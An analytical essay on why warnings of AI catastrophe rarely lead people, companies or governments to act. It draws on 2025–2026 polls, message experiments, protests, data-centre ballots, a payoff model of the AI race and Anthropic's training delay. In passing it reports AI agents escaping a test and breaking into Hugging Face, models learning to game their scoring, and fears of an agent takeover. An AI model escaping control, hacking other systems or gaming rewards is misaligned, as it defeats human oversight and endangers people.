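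The 2023 poll also contains a rough test of pluralistic ignorance. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, both above the 9% who said they thought so. If many people had kept their worry to themselves, the guesses should have been too low. But people may have understated their own fears to avoid seeming unhinged, and guessing what a whole country thinks is an unfamiliar task. The result is also more than three years old.

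### How AI ranks among other problems

Polls that make people choose between problems give a better idea of whether concern about AI might influence a vote or a donation. Researchers call an issue's rank in these polls its salience.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. The paper puts concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls, including this one. It also cites the survey as evidence that the public considers catastrophic risks unlikely. Both can be true, since people often worry about outcomes they do not expect.

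Seismic Foundation's press release for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes the public as ready to mobilise, and reports that people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current amount by three to one. But respondents could support more regulation without giving anything up, and the low ranking suggests that few would have put it ahead of their other concerns.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) most directly compares belief in AI extinction risk with the priority voters give to AI. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all respondents listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

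Those figures imply that believing in extinction hardly affected the ranking. Of the 27% of respondents who expected extinction, roughly 7% listed AI (about 2% of all respondents), compared with about 5% of the 73% who did not say extinction was likely (4% of all respondents). Because the published figures are rounded, the true difference could be somewhat larger, or there could be none.

Jain and a colleague argue, plausibly, that the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. But the headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Each person could name only two issues, and someone struggling with rent might name the cost of living while still being frightened of AI. People may also leave out problems they think politicians cannot solve. Still, a person who expected AI to kill their children within ten years would probably name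 it as one of the two, so many of the 27% must have meant something weaker or more distant.

AI's salience also seems to be rising. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, found in January that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. AI ranked much higher in a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Asking about the next five years probably raised that figure, because people who think AI is a minor problem today may expect it to grow.

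Chapman University's annual survey of American fears first asked about AI in spring 2026, so it cannot show that fears of AI have grown, as Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026) explains. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) nevertheless describes AI as climbing the list, with harm to the political process in third place and harm to the economy in seventh. About half of the roughly 1,200 respondents reported each fear. The margin of error was almost four percentage points, so the order of the third to tenth fears is uncertain. Neither of the two AI fears is about losing control of AI or extinction.

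In other surveys too, people's strongest concerns about AI are often about familiar problems that it might worsen. When the Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) repeated part of the Seismic survey in Sweden, respondents ranked war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society and expected AI to make both worse. A voter with these views might support strict rules on AI without naming AI as an important issue. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that respondents in an American study from October 2025 worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, out of 16 possible harms. Fifty-five percent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. Similarly, residents in Hurricane Sandy's path expected a severe storm but little harm to themselves.

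The midterm elections of November 2026 showed that some AI issues can influence voters. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one in their community. But CBS News (2026) reported on election night that when exit pollsters asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Opposition to a data centre is weak evidence of belief in AI catastrophe, because someone can object to its noise or its effect on electricity prices while thinking the AI it runs is harmless. The opposition does suggest that people respond more readily when the harm is local and they can see who might prevent it.

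### Reasonable grounds for doubt

Someone who has heard the warnings of AI catastrophe and rejects them may not be making a mistake. Residents can usually rely on hurricane forecasters, who have tracked thousands of storms. Nobody has a similar record of forecasting what happens when AI becomes more capable than people, and the experts disagree.

Katja Grace, whose essay on fire alarms challenged Yudkowsky, led a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%. A catastrophe with one cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause, so the higher figure for the narrower question suggests that many researchers had no settled estimate. The survey also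 predates several years of rapid progress in AI. Its estimates do not support confident predictions of doom, but they are too high for a layperson to treat the idea as a fantasy.

Some experts are more alarmed now. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring.

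That same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offered a less alarming view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast its effects arrive. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. A person persuaded by this view has a reason other than wishful thinking to doubt Christiano's three-year warning.

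These sceptics still recommend action. Kapoor and colleagues want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A voter who agrees with them might oppose a pause and still press the government to prepare for cyberattacks. A pollster who asks only about extinction or a pause would miss that kind of protective action.

People may also doubt the warnings because they distrust those who give them. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Such distrust may lead one person to dismiss an AI company's warning as an advertisement and another to fear AI more because people they distrust control it.

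When experts disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, a layperson can justifiably choose an estimate between theirs. Giving equal weight to one expert's estimate of 10% and another's of 0.1% produces an estimate of about 5%. Someone who responds to the disagreement by assuming that the chance is zero ignores the higher estimate and rounds down the lower one.

For an individual, though, doubts about response efficacy may matter more than doubts about the probability. Suppose a household of four values each of its lives at $10 million, as in the flood example, and could write to its representative using $20 worth of time. Under the cost rule, the letter is worth writing if p × e is greater than 20 / 40,000,000, or 1 in 2 million. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the letter has to prevent at least 1/200,000 of the expected harm. If the chance is 1%, it has to prevent at least 1/20,000.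 Replacing an alarmed expert's estimate with a much calmer one's therefore changes the required effect only tenfold, while two people's guesses about what one letter achieves could easily differ a thousandfold. Counting strangers' lives would make a far smaller effect worthwhile, but the household would still need some reason to think the letter helped at all.

### Whether people think they can do anything

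Several polls contain indirect evidence that people doubt they can affect what happens with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents in the Seismic survey saw technological change and AI as something that happens to them. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about AI's effect on jobs rarely connected the issue with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks driving the motorway all day. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, and said of where AI might lead, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

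The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. People tended to see the development of advanced AI as inevitable, yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that the technology was safe. Some of that support must have come from people who wanted a pause but did not expect one to happen. Because a campaign group ran the survey, it may also have encouraged people to favour a pause.

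Trust in the government is low as well. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May 2026 and found that about two-thirds doubted government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately. But in the Associated Press poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many people therefore want the government to do something they doubt it will do, and a more frightening warning would not remove that doubt.

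None of these pollsters reports asking an equivalent of the Katrina survey's question about whether the person could have found a way to leave. Without it, the Politico poll can't show how many of its 63% would act if they knew how, have already acted, or think acting is pointless. Agreeing that AI is dangerous is only one of the steps between a warning and an action.

Pollsters would learn more by asking about particular actions than by copying the Katrina question. For each action, they could ask whether people could do it, whether they thought it would reduce the danger, and whether they had done it in the past year. If asked only whether they were able to do something, nearly everyone could truthfully say yes, because almost any adult can sign a petition or phone a representative. But few people have the authority to make an AI company slow down, and one person's vote or phone call has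 an effect only if many others act too.

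## Experiments on whether AI warnings lead people to act

Unlike polls, experiments can show whether a warning changes what people do, if researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups and record what each group does next. Most experiments on AI warnings measure only what people believe or what they say they would do. Among the main studies, only one, by the British research group Social Change Lab, also gave people a real action to take.

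### Effects on belief

Warnings of catastrophe change beliefs, at least for a short time. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Those who read the headlines became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about AI's present harms. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. The experiments do not show that the extra concern lasted or that anyone acted on it.

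In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied the effect of a longer argument. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book that McCluskey reviewed, spoke at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised objections. About 180 people attended the hour-long event, and 89 answered the same questions before and after it. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50% to 70%.

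That rise looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, and the two figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed their minds most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

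People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study also had no comparison group. Before Soares spoke, 93% of these people already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which may be the most striking result. Kestin and Soares did not ask what any of them had done to reduce that risk.

Much shorter warnings can seem to have larger effects. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot experiment in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. At Harvard, only a third of people raised their estimates after an hour-long warning. The questions probably explain part of the difference, since people who have just read a warning can easily agree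 that it made them more concerned, while the Harvard audience had to give a new estimate. Many in that audience had also started with high estimates.

### Willingness to act, and one real petition

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings Americans thought would move them to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 people 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable, did worst.

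Forcing people to choose between messages is a good way to rank them, but it cannot show whether any of the messages would lead people to act. For example, a message about jobs might get 12% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction 11%. If most people slightly preferred the jobs message, the ranking could look the same as if the figures were 12% and 1%.

The evidence on themes is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, so three messages may be too few to judge a theme.

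In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a larger, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, which it describes in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. The lab registered its plans in advance and tested 11 arguments about AI's harms, including environmental damage, surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score.

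A score of exactly 100 for the top theme suggests that the lab rescaled its results so that the strongest argument would score 100. If so, the meaning of a score of 14 depends on what counts as zero, and it does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Suppose people rated their willingness from 1 to 7, and those who read about environmental harm averaged 4.3.

| What zero on the index stands for | Average rating after reading about extinction | Gap from environmental harm |
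|---|---|---|
| An average rating of 4.0, from people who read nothing | 4.04 | 0.26 points |
| The lowest possible rating, 1 | 1.46 | 2.84 points |

These ratings are invented, but ratings like those in the first row are more plausible, because reading a short text rarely shifts people's attitudes by nearly three points on a seven-point scale. The order of the themes is therefore more reliable than the impression that environmental arguments work seven times as well as extinction arguments.

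More than a quarter of the participants, at least 867 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation during the trial. Many people will evidently act when they are asked to take a quick step. But this figure combines people who read about different harms, so it does not show whether readers of the extinction argument signed less often. It also does not show how many people would have signed without reading anything. If the lab divided participants equally among the 11 arguments, each group had about 315 people, and the signing rates of two groups would have to differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

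Jobs ranked first in the American study but well behind environmental harm in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message, which may explain some of the difference. An online experiment led by Abel Brodeur also found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulation, but it measured opinions, not political acts.

People are also poor judges of what would motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a test of climate messages on 350,000 people. People told researchers that a gentle and polite message would motivate them, but urgent messages that told people what to do worked better in the field. This is a reason to give more weight to Social Change Lab's petition than to either study's ranking of themes.

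Campaigners ran or helped to write several of these studies, as the table shows.

| Study | Who ran it | What it measured | Result for extinction warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Academic researchers | Belief | More concern about catastrophe, no less about present harms |
| Kestin and Soares | A Harvard teacher and the speaker, who campaigns against building superhuman AI | Belief | Average estimate up 6 percentage points |
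| Trippenbach and colleagues | Staff of two non-profits and a campaign agency, who favour campaigning on present harms | Stated willingness | Last of six themes |
| Social Change Lab | Researchers who advise protest movements | Stated willingness and a real act | Last of 11 on willingness; signatures not separated by theme |

Social Change Lab's interests are mixed. It promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, and many of those campaigners would have preferred warnings about extinction to do better. But the lab also works on climate campaigns, has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, and now urges climate organisers to campaign against data centres.

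The lab found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act. It had expected anger to matter, and had written in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that anger was the most obvious ingredient of a movement. The association does not show that making people angry would get them to act, because people already inclined to protest may also anger more easily.

### Why extinction messages do badly

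Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people resist warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown experimentally that these reasons apply to warnings about AI, but some of their own results are relevant.

The first explanation is terror management theory, which holds that people become defensive when reminded that they will die. Yet messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, a topic that seldom brings death to mind. In focus groups on AI and children, participants kept returning to the suicides of two teenagers. In the experiment reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent.

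Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion. They argue that viewers could relate to it because many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, people will pay attention to mass death when it resembles something they know, and reluctance to think about death explains little of why warnings of extinction performed poorly.

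Misjudging exponential growth could make dangerous AI seem far away. A quantity that doubles every six months grows 64-fold in three years, but someone who expects the first six months' increase to keep repeating will predict only a sevenfold rise. Social Change Lab found that people were more willing to act on harms that were already happening, which fits this explanation, but people also put off distant problems when they have the dates right. Neither study varied how it explained the speed of AI progress. People can also accept an expert's warning without doing the calculation themselves.

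The third explanation has better evidence, though it comes from research on climate change. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) tested 17 ways of motivating 7,624 people. Emphasising social relevance worked best for getting them to share news articles. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025), people became most motivated when they imagined a future involving themselves and those close to them. A campaigner could write an extinction warning the same way, since extinction would kill the reader's family too.

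But personal relevance alone does not explain the British ranking. The environmental argument did better than the one about jobs, even though most workers in Britain are probably more likely to lose a job to AI than to run short of water because of a data centre.

Response efficacy could explain why. A data centre needs a planning application and a water permit, and elected officials can refuse both. Truthout describes how residents of Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, opposed Meta's plan for a huge data centre. They lost the first council vote in December 2021, but an anti-data-centre party then won a majority on the council, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land, and Meta had given up by July 2022. People who worry about extinction have no equally clear example of a campaign that worked. In climate research described by Stanford University (2026), the most effective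 messages gave examples of successful collective action.

All of these explanations assume that the warning should convince people, but some people have considered it and disagree. A reader commenting on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on campaign strategy, said they would join a movement against AI's visible harms but not one focused only on extinction, "because I think the arguments for it are wrong". One comment is little evidence of how common this view is, but widespread disbelief would produce the same low score as the other explanations. Researchers could distinguish disbelief from the other explanations by asking participants how likely they think extinction is and checking whether those who think it likely respond more to the warning.

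### Varying the means as well as the message

These experiments mostly vary what people read without changing their ability to act. Trippenbach and colleagues gave people nothing to sign. Social Change Lab used a petition, but its published result does not compare people who had an easy way to act with people who did not. So neither study can show whether people who fear extinction would act if they had an easy and effective way to do so.

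In the Ohio radon experiment, more undecided people ordered tests when ordering was easy. Researchers who had tested only the risk message might have concluded that these people did not care about radon.

A similar trial for AI would need four groups. Half of the participants would read a warning about extinction and half would read something unrelated. Within each half, some would receive a letter ready to send to their representative and the others would have to write their own. If 5% of one group sent a letter and 8% of another did, researchers would need about 1,060 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 4,200 altogether, which is not many more than Social Change Lab recruited. Testing whether the warning and the prewritten letter work better together would take several times as many.

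People may still think an easy step is useless, so researchers would also have to vary response efficacy, for example by telling some participants about letters that had helped to change a law. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* lists practical steps for people who fear a catastrophe but think they can do nothing. The career advice group could test whether feeling powerless keeps people from acting by sending the list to a random half of a group of worried readers and later asking both halves what they had done.

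### Whether campaigners should lead with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about harms to jobs and children first. They argue that public anger over these harms could produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as compulsory safety tests before release and independent audits. They concede that lawmakers might stop at something narrower, like age limits on chatbots. The strategy depends on anger leading to these broader laws, but the message experiments did not test whether it does. Someone angry about a data centre's water use may lose interest once the company builds it elsewhere.

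Campaigners may be able to warn about both present harms and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026 in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI. The firm recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test, and only then raising catastrophe. It found that this sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies. But focus groups are small, and liking a message is even weaker evidence that people will act than their saying they would.

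The experiments in which extinction ranked last also took place before the agents' escape became public. Trippenbach and colleagues had cited the very low number of online searches for "AI extinction" in support of their case. In September 2026, however, a warning of extinction reached more than 100 million accounts on X, and senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz took up the subject. Fortune (2026) takes this as a sign that politicians can now discuss extinction without damaging their careers. The episode shows that such a warning can get attention, but reading a post takes even less effort than signing a petition.

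Another reply is that extinction arguments have already worked on legislators. ControlAI, a British campaign group, used them to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly, and needed only three full-time staff to do it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges this success but argues for starting with nearer harms when addressing the public.

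A member of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, gives a similar account in a discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. The member thinks emails and meetings are changing some politicians' views on extinction, though "way too gradually". The member estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, but the group still makes extinction its main message to politicians.

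ControlAI's campaign led legislators to act, whereas most of the experiments did not try to measure action. This result is also compatible with extinction's low scores among the public. A convinced legislator can question a minister or vote for a bill, and ControlAI had a specific request ready, but an ordinary reader who finds the same argument convincing may have no obvious next step.

But the campaign does not show that the extinction argument persuaded the politicians who backed it. Members who agreed to a meeting may already have been sympathetic, and a personal briefing can be persuasive whatever its subject. Backing a campaign in public is also less politically risky than voting against one's party. ControlAI could test how much the argument matters by randomly assigning members to hear first about either extinction or a nearer danger, such as cyberattacks, and then comparing how many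 in each group agree to its request.

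## What those who take AI warnings seriously have done, and what stops them

People's actions on AI risk show how much they will give up to reduce it, which few polls measure, but not why most do so little. Someone who skips a protest may think the danger is imaginary or that protesting is useless. The reasons are also unclear when a company keeps training more powerful models or a government passes no law. But citizens, companies and governments have very different powers, which makes it easier to judge what is holding each back.

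### Marches and ballots

Few people have protested over AI, though attendance has grown quickly. A PauseAI protest in summer 2025 attracted a few dozen people. In February 2026, PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of several AI companies. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. On November 21, roughly 1,000 people joined another PauseAI march in London, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), which is equivalent to one in 9,000 Londoners.

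The people who marched in November seem to have believed the warnings. All three protesters quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* talked about human extinction or loss of control, and one wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems. The low turnout may not mean that few other people believe the warnings, since marching takes most of a day and one more marcher makes almost no difference. Signing Social Change Lab's petition took much less effort, and nearly as many people signed it in a single trial as marched in November.

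Hundreds of people joined another Pull the Plug march on December 5. The group's spokesperson, Ioan Marc Jones, said that many people were scared and "don't know what to do about AI", according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). As an organiser, Jones has an interest in believing that the public secretly agrees with him, but the obstacle he describes is a lack of means to act.

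On November 3, 2026, American voters decided local ballot measures on data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, from the news site Political Wire, cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states, most of which went against the industry. Capital B, a news organisation, reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures gave people a specific way to act that took almost no extra effort if they were already at the polls for the midterms, and a vote against the industry could directly restrict construction.

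The contrast with the marches suggests that people act more readily when acting is easy and effective, but the two groups also wanted different things. Opponents of data centres mostly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that technology executives agreed to calm local opposition by supporting schools or reducing energy costs. These concessions would not reduce the risk of AI escaping human control. President Trump also said that continued opposition would force data centres to go overseas or elsewhere. If so, blocking them locally would move the computers without slowing AI.

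A fairer test would be to ask voters about limits on the most powerful AI systems on the same ballot as a data centre. If they approved both, that would suggest the marches are small more from a lack of opportunity than a lack of belief. Protests are becoming harder to interpret because the campaigns to limit AI and to stop data centres are merging. Opponents of data centres travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff to join the December march, where one protester complained about jobs, farmland and water.

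### Why AI companies keep building

The heads of AI companies have far more power over the danger than any marcher, and several of them say publicly that it is real. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He did so because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

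Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, while their companies kept investing heavily in more capable systems. Paul Christiano, who warned in Toronto of an AI takeover within three years, is on OpenAI's board. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that AI causes a disaster within six months. These cases suggest that at least some of the people in charge believe the warnings.

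People who take AI warnings seriously usually say that competition stops them from acting. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. This is a coordination problem, in which each party would act if the others did, but gains little or loses by acting alone.

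Suppose two companies each earn $50 billion if they develop AI at the same speed, whether fast or slow. If only one slows down, it earns $20 billion and its rival earns $80 billion. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both race, 8% if one slows down and 2% if both slow down. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of $1 trillion. If both slow down, each can expect $50 billion − (0.02 × $1,000 billion), or $30 billion. The table shows what one company can expect in each case.

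| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | $30 billion gain | $60 billion loss |
| Company races | $0 | $50 billion loss |

Both companies do best if both slow down, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too. With these figures, slowing down is worthwhile only if a company thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to do the same. Outside inspectors could therefore lead a company to slow down by making it more confident that its rival will too, even if they had no power to punish anyone.

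The outcome also depends on how much the company cares about a catastrophe. If it counted one as a loss of less than $500 billion, it would race even if its rival slowed down, and would be tempted to cheat on any agreement. If it put the loss above $1.5 trillion, it would slow down whatever its rival did.

### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for its rivals. It has let evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants the law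 to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay applies to one stage of one model's training, and Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group expects the waiting periods to have a larger effect if companies keep to them for every new model.

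In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). The table combines both sets of estimates.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, if the wait is 60 to 90 days |
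| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, if the wait is 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, if the wait is 60 days |

Researchers lose little during a waiting period because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. But all the figures come from one model of a process that nobody has seen, so the two analyses do not confirm each other. They also leave out what Anthropic does with the time. If six weeks of security work prevented someone from stealing a dangerous model, the delay would have been worth far more than three days.

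Sceptics doubt that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date or could check the new one. Its author still believes that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also released two new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of that rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day. The rise therefore does not show that investors welcomed the delay, though it does suggest that the delay did not alarm them.

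The delay also has to be weighed against how fast Anthropic is moving overall. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

OpenAI has also held back a model on its own. On September 28, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can evidently act despite competition when its own staff find a specific fault in a product, but slowing down because of a general danger, with no obvious point at which to speed up again, seems much harder.

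### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the day after OpenAI halted its release, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: companies are supposed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. One aim is to keep models from hacking into other systems.

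Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) notes that it also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. In early December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

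The accord does not solve the coordination problem, because no company promised to slow down. An auditor could find excellent monitoring at every company while all of them raced. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, says that the companies already had controls of this kind and that some had spent September asking for binding federal oversight. By that account, those companies agreed to less than they had said they wanted.

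The accord may still make a later agreement easier. Amodei had warned that competitors might need government help to discuss limits on progress without breaking antitrust law. In *AI #188*, Mowshowitz interprets the accord as permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. They would also need a way to measure how fast each was progressing. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its models had improved at predicting text during pretraining, and proposed that other companies do the same. Such a measure would help only if companies reported it honestly and it tracked the abilities that make AI dangerous.

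### Whether "we cannot stop alone" is an excuse

Critics say that competition is a convenient excuse. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who thinks that when a company known for safety builds advanced AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". If he is right, each company that says it can't stop because of its rivals also gives them a reason to continue. Amodei thinks a leading company can draw others towards better safety practices, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

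Lost revenue is a weak defence of racing for someone who believes the danger is extreme. In the two-company example, a company would slow down alone if it counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than $1.5 trillion. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so even a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh any company's profits. A leader who cares about all those lives can justify racing only by doubting response efficacy, arguing that slowing down alone would hardly reduce the danger or would increase it by letting a less careful rival take the lead.

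Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He puts American companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases, so a long pause by Anthropic or even the whole United States could give up the lead. Lifland sees the same short lead as a reason to seek an international agreement, because he expects that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, which only such an agreement could provide. He wants the United States to pause AI research now, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. They disagree about whether China would respond to restraint by negotiating or by catching up, and neither has much evidence.

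One way to test the excuse is to ask what a company would do if its rivals agreed to stop. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects Amodei would not. That suspicion is supported by Amodei's description of a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and by the reasons he gives. He cites the threat from authoritarian states, but also AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. The last two reasons would remain even if every rival agreed to stop.

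Amodei refuses to pause partly out of a limited disbelief: he thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small". The coordination problem better explains why Anthropic has slowed down by weeks when he would like the industry to gain a year or more.

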